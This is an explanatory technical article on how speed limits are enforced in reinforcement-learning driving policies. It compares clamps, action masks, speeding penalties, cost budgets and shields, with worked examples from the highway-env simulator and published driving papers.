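# Speed Limits in Learned Driving Policies: Blocking Actions, Learning from Reward, and Shielding

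## Where a speed limit can be placed in a driving policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it towards higher scores. For a car, this training produces a policy, which is a function that takes what the car observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Nobody writes this function line by line, so the designer can't add a speed limit with one line of code, as in an ordinary program. Instead, the designer can block actions that would break the limit, lower the score for speeding during training so that the policy learns to avoid it, or add a separate checker, called a shield, that overrules the policy's unsafe choices before the car carries them out.

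### A car on a three-lane highway

The open-source simulator highway-env provides a case small enough to work through by hand. One learning car shares a straight highway with simulated traffic, and once a second its policy picks one of five meta-actions. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Actions* lists them as lane left, idle (here "hold"), lane right, faster and slower. A meta-action changes the target lane or the target speed (which engineers call a set-point), and a lower-level controller works the throttle and steering to drive the car towards that target.

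The Farama Foundation's *Control* lists the default speed set-points as 20, 25 and 30 m/s (72, 90 and 108 km/h). The standard highway has four lanes. The three-lane road comes with a faster-running variant, which the Farama Foundation configures with 20 other vehicles, 30-second runs and five simulation steps per decision.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the policy picks "faster", which moves the set-point to 30 m/s. The controller makes acceleration proportional to the gap between set-point and speed. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* divides that gap by 0.6 seconds, so the car begins to accelerate at 5/0.6, or about 8.3 m/s², which few real cars could do at that speed. By the next decision the car is moving at about 29.3 m/s. Its speed approaches 30 m/s from below without passing it, so here a limit on the set-point also limits the speed.

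According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the policy by default receives only five rows of data, one per vehicle, starting with its own. Each row gives the vehicle's position and velocity, with a flag that marks whether the row describes a real vehicle. Reinforcement learning theory distinguishes such an observation from the state, which is everything about the road and traffic that affects what happens next. The observation leaves out the speed limit and the other drivers' intentions, which are both part of the state.

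After each decision the simulator returns a reward, a number that scores the second just past. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* gives the default weights: up to 0.4 for speed, rising in a straight line from zero at 20 m/s to the full amount at 30; up to 0.1 for keeping right; and −1 for a collision, which also ends the run. The simulator then adds 1 to the total and divides by 1.5, so that every reward falls between 0 and 1. For a car driving steadily in the right-hand lane without a crash, this comes to:

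| Set-point | Reward per second | Speed actions that have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.73 | faster |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 0.87 | faster, slower |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.00 | slower |

Some simulators keep rewards above zero because, as the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains, negative rewards can lead a policy to crash early, which stops the losses. MetaDrive does not follow this convention. Its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a reward for speed, measured against a maximum of 80 km/h, and negative rewards for crashing and for leaving the road.

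A policy that maximised only the next second's reward would drive badly, since the price of a poor decision often arrives later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A training example in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* sets γ to 0.8, which corresponds to a horizon of about five steps, or five seconds on this highway. A reward ten seconds away then counts for about a tenth of its face value.

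Steady driving in the right-hand lane has a return of about 5 at 30 m/s and about 3.7 at 20 m/s. If the faster plan ends in a crash in the fourth second, its return is at most 2.6, which is lower than the slower plan's. If the crash comes only in the eleventh second, the faster plan still has the higher return, about 4.5, although the car has ten more decisions in which to slow down.

### From scores to an action

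Many policies are neural networks that give each action a raw score, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all the actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates this with four actions whose logits are all 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. On the highway, if "faster" had a logit of 2 and the other four meta-actions had logits of 1, "faster" would have a probability of about 0.40 and each of the others about 0.15. The car draws its action at random with these probabilities, and training raises the logits of actions that led to high returns.

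Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. A policy that samples its actions will therefore sometimes pick "faster" when the car is already at its speed limit, however low the logit for that action, unless something outside the network removes the option.

Other policies choose the action with the highest Q-value, which is the expected return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. The *Getting Started* example trains a policy of this type, a deep Q-network (DQN), for 20,000 decisions. During training, such a policy must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or it would never learn their value. It commonly does this by picking an action at random with a small probability ε. Murphy points out that every action then keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. With ε at 0.1 and five meta-actions, a car at its limit would try "faster" at least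 once in fifty decisions on average, whatever it had learned.

That may not matter much in a simulator, but it would on a road. This is one reason to consider the training period and the finished policy separately when someone claims that a method keeps a car within a limit.

### Three things called a speed limit

Some speed limits describe what the vehicle can physically do. In highway-env, the limit is 40 m/s forwards or backwards, and the code in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* slows the car down if it exceeds that. CommonRoad, another driving simulator, handles this differently. In *No velocity restriction for ego vehicle?*, a thread on the CommonRoad forum, Annabel reported that a simulated BMW 320i exceeded its stated maximum of 50.8 m/s. The reply was that the software sets acceleration to zero once the speed exceeds the maximum, so a car already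 above the maximum can stay there. A physical limit needs no learning or enforcement in a real vehicle, but a simulator must model it correctly.

The highest set-point, 30 m/s, is the designer's choice rather than a mechanical limit of the car. The designer can change it by passing a different list of target speeds to the simulator. A minimum speed is usually the designer's choice too. The lowest set-point here is 20 m/s, so the learning car cannot choose to drive at 15 m/s behind a traffic jam. This is tolerable in the default traffic because the other cars start at 21 to 24 m/s, which is 70 to 80 per cent of the road's speed limit, and the learning car can at least begin by falling in behind them.

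Legal speed limits vary by road and sometimes by vehicle. *Class SpeedLimit*, in the Robot Operating System (ROS) documentation, describes how map software can represent a limit. Traffic signs start the limit, other signs cancel it, and each affected stretch of lane refers back to the sign. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Speed limits* explains how mappers record separate limits for lorries and buses. It also has a label for minimum-speed signs, so some roads have a legal minimum.

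In highway-env the legal limit and the designer's bound are separate numbers in the code, but they are easy to confuse because both default to 30 m/s. If someone lowered the road's limit to 25 m/s, the learning car would keep its set-point of 30 m/s and still earn the highest reward at that speed, and nothing in its observations would indicate that the limit had changed. The other cars would start at 17.5 to 20 m/s, at or below the slowest speed the learning car can select.

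The simplest form of blocking, which removes "faster" from the car's options, can also fail when the limit falls. If a car at 30 m/s enters a 25 m/s zone, the policy can still pick "hold" and drive through the whole zone at 30 m/s. Even if it picks "slower" exactly at the sign, and the controller brakes much harder than most passengers would like, the car is still about 0.7 m/s over the limit one second and 28 metres later. Preventing further acceleration is enough to enforce a fixed top speed, but the car may have to start braking before the sign to obey a changing legal limit.

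### Where the limit can sit

There are five usual places for a limit of any of these kinds:

- A clamp is a rule in the simulator or vehicle that ignores "faster" at the limit, so that the command acts like "hold".
- An action mask is a list, computed afresh in each state, of the actions the policy may choose; all others get probability zero.
- A penalty is a negative reward for each moment of speeding, which leaves the action available and makes it unattractive.
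- A cost budget counts time spent speeding separately from the reward, and training seeks the highest reward that keeps this count under a set figure.
- A shield uses a specification and a model of the car to allow only actions from which the specification can still be kept.

Highway-env clamps the speed set-point, so if the policy outputs "faster" at 30 m/s, the set-point does not change. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* also includes a function that a mask could use. It lists the available actions, leaving out "faster" at the top set-point and "slower" at the bottom one. The policy in the *Getting Started* example trains with only the clamp and does not use this list.

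That default illustrates the disagreement over these methods. The clamp keeps the policy from speeding, but the policy doesn't learn a speed limit, because "faster" and "hold" have the same result at 30 m/s. If a designer later adds a set-point of 35 m/s, "faster" will accelerate the car past 30 m/s. The reward won't discourage this, because its speed term is flat above 30 m/s.

Engineers who favour blocking see little need for the policy to learn the speed limit, since it is known in advance and can be checked with a line of arithmetic. *HOPE* (2024), which describes a planner for parking, argues that masks free the policy to work on complex decisions instead of constraints that a program can calculate. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) uses a mask to keep the car within the road's speed limit for much the same reason, so that training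 can focus on tactics such as when to merge.

*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) argues that a policy that has learned to avoid a bad action may still choose it, because observations and the learned model vary. A similar problem arose in *MARVEL* (2023), where a traffic-management system uses learned policies to set the variable speed limits displayed along a highway. The limit at one sign may not exceed the limit at the next sign downstream by more than a fixed step. Training penalised violations heavily, but even a large penalty could not guarantee that none would occur, so the system also masks the forbidden choices during testing.

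The opposing argument is that the block may fail in a real car, which may have an out-of-date map, misread a sign, or run its policy on new software that lacks the old check. A policy that has only driven with the block in place has had no chance to learn from experience that speeding is a mistake. Huang and Ontañón trained policies with a mask in a strategy game and then removed it, and the average score fell on every map size they tried. A game differs from highway driving, and the masked moves were mostly useless, whereas each step up in the car's set-point increases its reward. If anything, that gives a policy without its block a stronger incentive to break the rule.

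Learning the limit has a similar weakness, because a policy can learn to respect a changing limit only if it can observe that limit. A policy that observes only positions and velocities cannot tell a road with a 25 m/s limit from one with a 30 m/s limit, however large the penalty. Both methods depend on a correct source for the current limit. With a mask, the code that blocks actions needs the limit while the car is driving. With a penalty, the training process needs it to score the car, and the policy needs it again on the road.

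## The case for blocking the actions

Supporters of blocking want a program to check the speed limit so that training can focus on problems for which nobody has a good rule. One such problem is deciding whether to overtake a lorry, which depends on what several other drivers do over the next ten seconds.

They can also argue that a policy without a block wastes some of its training experience. Suppose the highway-env car had five evenly spaced set-points, from 20 to 40 m/s, on a road with a limit of 30 m/s, and picked its meta-actions at random, roughly as an untrained policy does. A step up would be as likely as a step down, so in the long run (crashes aside) the car would spend equal time at each set-point. It would make two fifths of its decisions with an illegal set-point. What it learned from those decisions about gaps and lane changes would apply to speeds at which the trained car should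 never drive.

### From Q-masking to three masks

The idea of blocking actions is older than its use in cars. In 2003, *A New Way to Introduce Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning* proposed shortening Q-learning, the family of methods that estimate Q-values, by restricting the available actions in some states. The restrictions did not apply in designated "exception states", and another mechanism freed the learner when the restrictions had trapped it.

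In driving, blocking actions goes back to a 2017 workshop paper by Mukadam, Cosgun, Nakhaei and Fujimura, *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which applied a DQN to lane changes on a freeway. Their technique, Q-masking, lets the network score every action but restricts the choice to the permitted ones.

Niu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method*, describe a similar mask for a simulated ambulance or fire engine. If the action with the highest Q-value would take the vehicle past its maximum speed or off the edge of the road, the program rejects it and takes the next-best action. The researchers use the mask to reduce the number of training runs the policy needs to learn traffic rules.

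Nakhaei and Fujimura also worked on *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, with Yeping Hu as first author. It extends the single mask to three:

- The kinematic mask keeps acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² in ordinary driving.
- The traffic-rule mask keeps the car within the road's limit, which is 20 or 15 m/s in their simulator, with an exception for merging cars.
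- The safety mask keeps enough distance from the car in front.

If any of the three blocks an action, the policy cannot choose it. The kinematic mask was also meant to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 1 m/s³, but this turned out to be unnecessary. The policy acts five times a second, and each of its ordinary actions changes the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², so these actions stay within the jerk limit even without a mask.

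Because of these same small steps, checking the car's next speed against the limit is not enough to enforce it. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs ten decisions, or two seconds, to bring its acceleration gently down to zero, and it gains another 1.8 m/s in that time. If the mask checked only the speed at the next decision, a car in a 20 m/s zone could reach 19.9 m/s at full acceleration. Every gentle action would then take the car over the limit, so the mask would leave only the emergency brake.

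Hu and colleagues have a remedy for this in their safety mask. It takes its cap on acceleration from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers follow one another. On an open road the cap is approximately

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the speed limit and δ a constant that sets how sharply the cap falls. With a at 2 m/s² and δ at 4, a common value, the cap in a 20 m/s zone is about 1.4 m/s² at 15 m/s, 0.4 at 19 and zero at 20. The car therefore eases off well before it reaches the limit, at a rate that its small steps can follow.

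Their policy completed all 100 test scenarios without a collision, but this is not evidence for masking because every method they compared used the same masks.

### What a mask adds to highway-env's clamp

Highway-env makes it easy to compare a mask with a clamp, because its code contains both a clamp and the list of available actions that a mask would need. The Farama Foundation's list always includes "hold", so it is never empty. It also includes a change to any reachable neighbouring lane, "faster" unless the car is at the top set-point, and "slower" unless it is at the bottom one. The test for "faster" uses the set-point, not the car's current speed, so a car accelerating through 27 m/s towards the top set-point of 30 m/s can no longer choose "faster".

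The function that carries out actions does not check this list. It passes any of the five commands to the vehicle, and according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, an unavailable action has the same effect as "hold".

These duplicates of "hold" change what the car does when it explores. The table gives the chance that a uniformly random choice leaves both the lane and the set-point unchanged.

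| Set-point and lane | Actions on the list | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, middle lane | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 30 m/s, middle lane | 4 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 4 |
| 30 m/s, right-hand lane | 3 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 3 |

In the middle lane at top speed, the mask cuts the share of random choices that change nothing from 40 to 25 per cent. The shares for "slower" and each of the two lane changes rise from 20 to 25 per cent, so the masked car brakes more often while it explores. If every lane were a middle lane, a car acting at random with only the clamp would make a third of its decisions at each of the three speed set-points. With the mask, it would make about 31 per cent at the top, 38 per cent in the middle and 31 per cent at the bottom.

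This gain is modest for a policy that explores on only a tenth of its decisions. It also complicates comparisons, because if a masked car learned faster than a clamped one, part of the difference could come from its extra braking and lane changes.

The clamp's second drawback is that the learner cannot learn from its mistake when the surrounding system just rejects a forbidden action. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) raises this problem for industrial robots and power grids. In highway-env, a DQN must also estimate the same value twice at the top set-point, once for "faster" and once for "hold". A mask removes the duplicate estimate but gives the policy no more information about the limit than the clamp does.

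Neither the list nor the clamp accounts for the legal limit. A mask that enforced it would have to remove "faster" whenever the next set-point exceeded the lane's limit. If the limit had just dropped below the current set-point, the mask would also have to remove "hold" and both lane changes, since all three leave the set-point unchanged. Only "slower" would remain, so the car could not change lanes until its set-point was within the limit.

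### Masking a policy that samples its actions

For a softmax policy, the program applies the mask to the logits before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the third of Huang and Ontañón's four actions, which all have logits of 1.0, is invalid. The program replaces that action's logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Softmax then gives the third action a probability of effectively zero and each of the others a probability of one third.

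In the earlier highway example, masking "faster" at the speed limit would remove its 40 per cent chance and raise each of the other actions from 15 to 25 per cent. The other actions keep their proportions to one another, which is why people describe masking as renormalising the probabilities.

Masking also changes the training. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher returns, takes the action that the policy chose and calculates how the logarithm of its probability would change if each logit rose slightly. It multiplies these numbers by the return and moves the logits accordingly. For softmax, the number for the chosen action is one minus its probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability. Huang and Ontañón work this out for a case in which the policy chose the first action and received a return of 1:

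| | First action (chosen) | Second | Third (invalid) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the invalid action's logit with a constant before the softmax, so the original logit has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. The update neither encourages nor discourages "faster" in a state where the mask blocks it.

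Huang and Ontañón prove that policy-gradient methods remain valid when actions are masked. The theorem behind these methods concerns the policy that actually acts, here the masked policy, and requires its probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's weights. They are, because in any given state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The gradient computed with the mask applied is therefore the policy gradient of the masked policy.

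The proof applies to the network combined with the mask. It does not show that masking speeds up learning, or that the network would behave well without the mask. The network computes its logits from the same weights at every speed, so training at 25 m/s, where "faster" is rewarded, can still raise the logit for "faster" at 30 m/s.

The proof also requires the program to use the mask consistently. If the program draws actions from the masked probabilities but calculates the gradient from the unmasked ones, it updates the policy as though a different policy had been driving. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. Many algorithms go over a batch of recorded decisions several times, so the program has to record the mask along with each decision and reapply it on every pass.

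### Masking Q-values

A Q-learning policy has no probabilities to renormalise, but its training must apply the mask in three places. The Farama Foundation's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* describes them for a taxi on a small grid. The taxi has six actions (four moves, pick up and drop off), and the simulator supplies a list of ones and zeros that marks which are valid.

The first place is exploration, where the program draws its random action from the valid ones only. The second is the greedy choice, where it takes the valid action with the highest Q-value. The third is easier to overlook because no car moves when it happens. After each step, Q-learning revises its estimate by the rule

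Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward, s′ the next state and α the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is the policy's estimate of the best it can do from the next state onwards. It must run over only those actions a′ that the mask permits in s′.

For example, a car driving steadily at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane earns a reward of 1 per second, so "hold" is worth 5 when γ is 0.8. Suppose the network gives "faster" a value of 6 in that state. The estimate for "hold" settles at the correct value of 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 if the maximum skips "faster", but it settles too high, at 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, if the maximum includes it.

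The mask prevents this error from being corrected, because the car never tries "faster" at 30 m/s and so never gets experience showing that 6 is too high. The error also spreads to earlier decisions. At 25 m/s, accelerating to 30 gets 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 0.8 points too much credit, which could be enough to make the policy choose a gap it should have avoided. An estimate that is too low doesn't cause this problem, because the update uses only the highest estimate.

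Niu and colleagues describe applying their speed mask only when the vehicle chooses the greedy action. Their update formula takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, and each stored experience contains an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, with no list of valid actions. Their trained vehicle had no collisions in simulated traffic, but the simulator also blocked unsafe lane changes, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the unmasked maximum.

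A program can rebuild the missing list only if the next observation contains everything the mask depends on. In highway-env, the mask depends on the set-point, but the default observation gives the car's velocity, which differs from the set-point while the car is changing speed. Storing the list with each experience is therefore safer.

### Restricting the speeds themselves

Some designers let the policy choose from a list of legal speeds instead of choosing "faster" or "slower". In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses twice a second from six actions, each combining a speed of 0, 3 or 5 m/s with either staying in lane or changing lane. The IDM then turns the chosen speed into an acceleration and brakes for any car in front, so the policy does not have to learn to brake.

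A menu of target speeds works better than "faster" and "slower" actions when the limit falls. If a car at 30 m/s enters a 25 m/s zone, the program removes 30 from the menu, so the policy can only choose a lawful speed next. The menu has no "hold" action that would keep the car at 30. The policy can also slow down and change lane in the same decision.

However, the controller must handle larger jumps in target speed. If the policy chose 30 m/s while the car was travelling at 20 m/s, highway-env's controller would initially request an acceleration of nearly 17 m/s², far more than a road car can produce. The program also has to remove speeds above the new limit from the menu before the car reaches the sign, so that the car has time to brake.

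Bouton and colleagues did not restrict lane changes in the same way. The gaps in their traffic were only about 2 metres, and a rule requiring a larger gap would have made the merge nearly impossible. The case for blocking an action is strongest when the action is never needed. This is easier to claim for speeding than for merging into a small gap.

A policy can also choose its target speed from a continuous range that the program calculates. In *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker, 2022), the policy chooses four numbers every second: a target speed, a position across the road, and a time for reaching each. A formula gives the range of speeds that the car can reach from its current state, in the time chosen for the speed change, without breaking its acceleration limits. The program then restricts the policy's target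 speed to that range.

Their bounds are physical, but a legal limit can be added to them. In their design, speed follows a cubic curve that ends with zero acceleration. If the curve also starts with zero acceleration, the peak acceleration is one and a half times the average. For a car at 25 m/s, with two seconds to change speed and acceleration or braking of at most 3 m/s², the target speed can therefore be anywhere from 21 to 29 m/s. Where the legal limit is 27 m/s, the program would lower the upper bound to 27.

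The car can exceed the speed limit even when the target speed is capped. Suppose it reaches 27 m/s while still accelerating at 2 m/s², and the policy sets a target of 27 m/s for two seconds later. Because the curve has to reduce the acceleration smoothly, the speed rises to about 27.6 m/s before falling back. The overshoot is only about 2 km/h, but a designer who wanted a strict limit would have to check the speed along the whole curve.

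Mirchevska and colleagues report that the trained policy very rarely chose a speed outside the permitted range. They trained it on half a million recorded decisions, made at random within that range, so the data contained no examples from outside it.

When the policy controls the throttle directly, the program limits the range of accelerations instead of shortening a list of actions. In highway-env's continuous mode, the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the Farama Foundation's code maps linearly to an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s². If a car is travelling at 28 m/s, the limit is 30 m/s, and the next decision is one second away, the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² without exceeding the limit. The program can enforce this by clipping, which reduces any higher acceleration to 2 m/s², or by rescaling, which maps the policy's output range to accelerations between −5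 and 2 m/s².

Clipping is the continuous counterpart of the clamp. Every output from 0.4 to 1 has the same effect, so the policy can't learn to distinguish them. Rescaling, like a mask, gives each output a different effect, but that effect changes with the speed. An output of zero keeps the current speed at 20 m/s but brakes at 1.5 m/s² when the speed is 28 m/s.

The shift is greatest at the limit, where the rescaled range runs from −5 to 0 and only an output of exactly 1 keeps the speed constant. A policy choosing outputs uniformly at random would brake at 2.5 m/s² on average, compared with 1.25 m/s² under clipping. As with the discrete mask, the stricter form of blocking makes a car at the limit brake more during exploration. For rescaling to work well, the policy needs the speed and the limit as inputs, because the acceleration each output produces depends on both.

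Rescaling does not need a proof like Huang and Ontañón's, as long as training works with the number u, because the conversion of u into an acceleration can then be treated as part of the car the policy controls, just as the engine is.

### Keeping hard limits outside learning

The arguments so far concern efficiency. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue that some limits should stay outside learning because training on reward handles rare disasters poorly.

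In one example, a policy is learning to overtake. A run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a run with an accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average reward by p × r. When that product is small, the policy can earn a higher average reward by driving recklessly, because the reward from completing more manoeuvres exceeds the loss from accidents. To hold accidents to a probability of p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p.

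A penalty that large makes the rewards extremely noisy. Their lemma puts the variance of the reward at no less than

pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is close to pr² when r is much larger than 1/p. Suppose the designer will accept one accident in a billion runs and sets r at ten billion. The variance is then about a hundred billion, which corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 300,000, although ordinary runs differ by at most 2 points. Measuring the average reward to within about 0.1 would take some ten trillion runs, and training needs the gradient of that average, which is harder still to estimate.

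Policy-gradient methods commonly reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They add that any method that learns from the average reward must sample about 1/p runs to include one accident, where p is the probability of an accident per run. Their own merging runs last about 25 seconds, so a billion of them would take nearly 800 years of driving.

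The solution divides the policy in two. The learned part chooses "desires": a target speed between zero and a maximum, a position across the road, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then searches for the path over the next second that best fits those desires. Hard constraints prevent the path from leaving the road or coming too close to the predicted path of another vehicle.

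This design may not strictly enforce the speed limit. The policy cannot set a target speed above the maximum, but the planner treats the target as a preference, with a penalty that grows as the square of the deviation. It weighs that penalty against others, such as the one for failing to reach a crossing point half a second before another car. A path that briefly exceeded the maximum could therefore score best, unless the designer also made the maximum a hard constraint. The only test was a demonstration on a merging problem. It used proprietary software, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not regard it as a reproducible experiment.

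The variance argument is sound for accidents, but most speeding is neither rare nor delayed. An untrained policy will speed in almost every run if nothing stops it, and the simulator can measure the offence as it happens. The penalty can also be small. On the example highway, driving at 30 m/s earns 0.13 points a second more than driving at 25 m/s, so a penalty of 0.2 points a second would remove the incentive to speed in a 25 m/s zone.

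The penalty can be this small because choosing to drive faster leads to speeding every time, whereas reckless overtaking very rarely causes an accident. If half of all 30-second runs involved speeding throughout, and each of those lost 6 points, the penalties would have a variance of 9, compared with a hundred billion in the accident example. The lemma therefore gives no reason to prefer a mask to a penalty for ordinary speeding.

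It could still apply to an unusual limit, such as a temporary sign that appears in one run in 100,000, but a designer can easily fix this by putting the sign in more training runs. Hu and colleagues built a simulator in which the speed limit can be set at random. Accidents are harder to add this way because they depend on what the policy does.

The lemma applies in full if the reward penalises only the crashes that speeding causes, and not the speeding itself. This is a good argument for having a speed limit in training, because the limit targets speeding, which is common and measurable, instead of the rare crashes it causes. A penalty for speeding has this advantage as much as a mask does.

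Only the simpler half of the 2016 argument carries over to speeding, namely that training on an average cannot rule anything out. Suppose a penalty had taught a softmax policy to choose "faster" at the limit only once in a thousand decisions. At one decision a second, a car that stayed at the limit would still choose it three or four times an hour. Making the finished policy always take its most probable action would remove these random errors, but not the cases in which the network wrongly ranks "faster" first. A mask with the correct limit blocks "faster" in both cases.

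## The case for learning the limit from reward

A speed mask blocks actions that would break the limit, but the policy must still choose among the lawful speeds, and the legal maximum is often a poor guide to which one is safe. A road with a limit of 25 m/s may have a sharp bend, a row of parked cars or a crest that hides the traffic beyond it. Supporters of learning the limit from reward argue that one training process should weigh these hazards along with the legal limit, because the policy has to learn to choose a safe speed anyway.

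They can also argue that a policy can learn from a penalty when to start braking. The penalty applies only while the car is speeding, but training maximises the return, so the penalty also affects earlier decisions. In highway-env, each extra metre per second between 20 and 30 m/s earns 0.04 points a second before the simulator rescales the total. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is approaching a 25 m/s zone, the designer subtracts 0.3 points for every second above the limit, and slowing down gently takes four seconds. A car that starts braking at the sign loses 1.2 points in penalties. A car that starts four seconds earlier incurs no penalty but earns 0.8 points less in speed reward, so it finishes 0.4 points ahead. The policy can learn this by trial and error, whereas with a mask someone has to write the rule for when braking must begin.

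The result depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.8, a penalty four seconds away is weighted at 41 per cent of its full value, and braking four seconds early becomes slightly worse than braking at the sign.

The policy also has to observe the new limit in time to brake. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a city-driving policy whose input includes an overhead image that shows speed signs and reaches 78 metres ahead of the car. Braking from 80 to 30 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 71 metres, so the image reaches just far enough.

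A policy that has learned to obey the speed limit needs no list of permitted actions while driving, although it still needs the current limit as an input. This saves more work when the actions affect speed indirectly. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that chooses the car's jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with jerk capped at 2 m/s³ and acceleration at 2 m/s². A mask would have to allow for the additional 1 m/s that a car at full acceleration gains before it can stop accelerating, but a policy trained with a penalty for speeding can learn this from experience.

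### Slower than the target speed

MILER is also the best example of a policy that learned to drive more slowly than it was asked to. Steinecker and colleagues trained it entirely in a simple simulator, where it learned to follow a rough route around obstacles on roads, gravel and grass. They then used it to drive two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a 3 km test track, with no human intervention.

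During training, the simulator gave the policy a target speed that changed at random. One part of the reward peaked at the target and fell to zero 1 m/s above it, so the target worked much like a speed limit that the policy could observe. A separate penalty applied whenever the car exceeded a "safe" speed. The simulator computed this as the lowest of three limits based on how sharply the car was turning, how close it was to obstacles and how rough the ground was.

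When the target rose above 40 km/h, the policy did not speed up to match it. On the fastest straight of the test track, where the target was 40 km/h, the car reached only 33.6 km/h. Steinecker and colleagues think the cause was the policy's short view, which does not affect any of the three safe-speed limits. The policy receives a 60-metre-long overhead image centred on the car, so it sees at most 30 metres ahead. They calculate that the car needs 21.4 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 28.4 metres from 35 km/h.

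The same calculation gives a stopping distance of about 36 metres from 40 km/h, which is farther than the policy can see. To stop within 30 metres, a car can drive at no more than about 36 km/h, which is close to the speed the real car reached. If this explanation is right, the policy learned from simulated collisions to drive slowly enough to stop within its field of view, although the reward contained no such rule.

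The evidence is only suggestive, because Steinecker and colleagues did not train a second policy with a longer view to see whether it drove faster. The learned caution was also uneven, since the car slowed down for one construction barrier but approached the next rather hastily. Training included no moving traffic. The car's low speed in tall grass came directly from the penalty for rough ground.

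An engineer who knows the sensors' range and the brakes' strength can also calculate the 36 km/h limit and add it to a mask. The argument for learning is stronger where no such formula exists, such as when a child might step out from between parked cars.

### How large a penalty has to be

On a road with a limit of 25 m/s, a penalty of 0.3 points a second outweighs the extra 0.2 points that the highway-env car earns each second by driving steadily at 30 m/s. That penalty is still too small if a short burst of speeding brings a benefit that lasts longer.

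Suppose the car is driving at the speed limit of 25 m/s in a lane that ends in five seconds. A lorry in the next lane is 25 metres ahead, travelling at 20 m/s. If the car keeps to the limit, it draws level with the lorry just as the lane ends, so it has to merge behind the lorry and drive at 20 m/s for the next 20 seconds. If the car drives at 30 m/s for those five seconds, it can merge in front of the lorry and continue at 25 m/s.

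If we ignore the time needed to change speed, speeding earns an extra 1.0 point in the first five seconds and avoids a loss of 4.0 points in the next 20. The penalties come to 1.5 points, so the car still gains a net 3.5 points by breaking the limit. The penalty would have to exceed 1.0 point a second to remove the incentive.

These figures leave out discounting, which reduces the benefit more than the penalty because most of the benefit comes later. The table shows the smallest penalty, in points per second, that removes the incentive to speed.

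| Discount factor per second | Steady speeding | Speeding past the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A designer who raises the discount factor to make the car brake earlier for signs may also have to raise the penalty to keep it from speeding past lorries.

A very large penalty can lead a policy that samples its actions to drive slower than the limit requires. An accidental "faster" leads to speeding at 25 m/s but not at 20 m/s. If the policy chose "faster" by accident once in 50 decisions and each time sped for two seconds, a penalty above about 5 points a second would make it more rewarding to stay at 20 m/s.

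The shape of the penalty also matters if the policy can choose any speed. A flat penalty of 0.3 is the same for exceeding the limit by 1 m/s as by 5, so a policy that speeds has no reason to stay below 30 m/s. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess avoids this, but it barely punishes small offences. If it reaches 0.3 points a second at 5 m/s over the limit, the most rewarding speed is about 1.7 m/s, or 6 km/h, above the limit.

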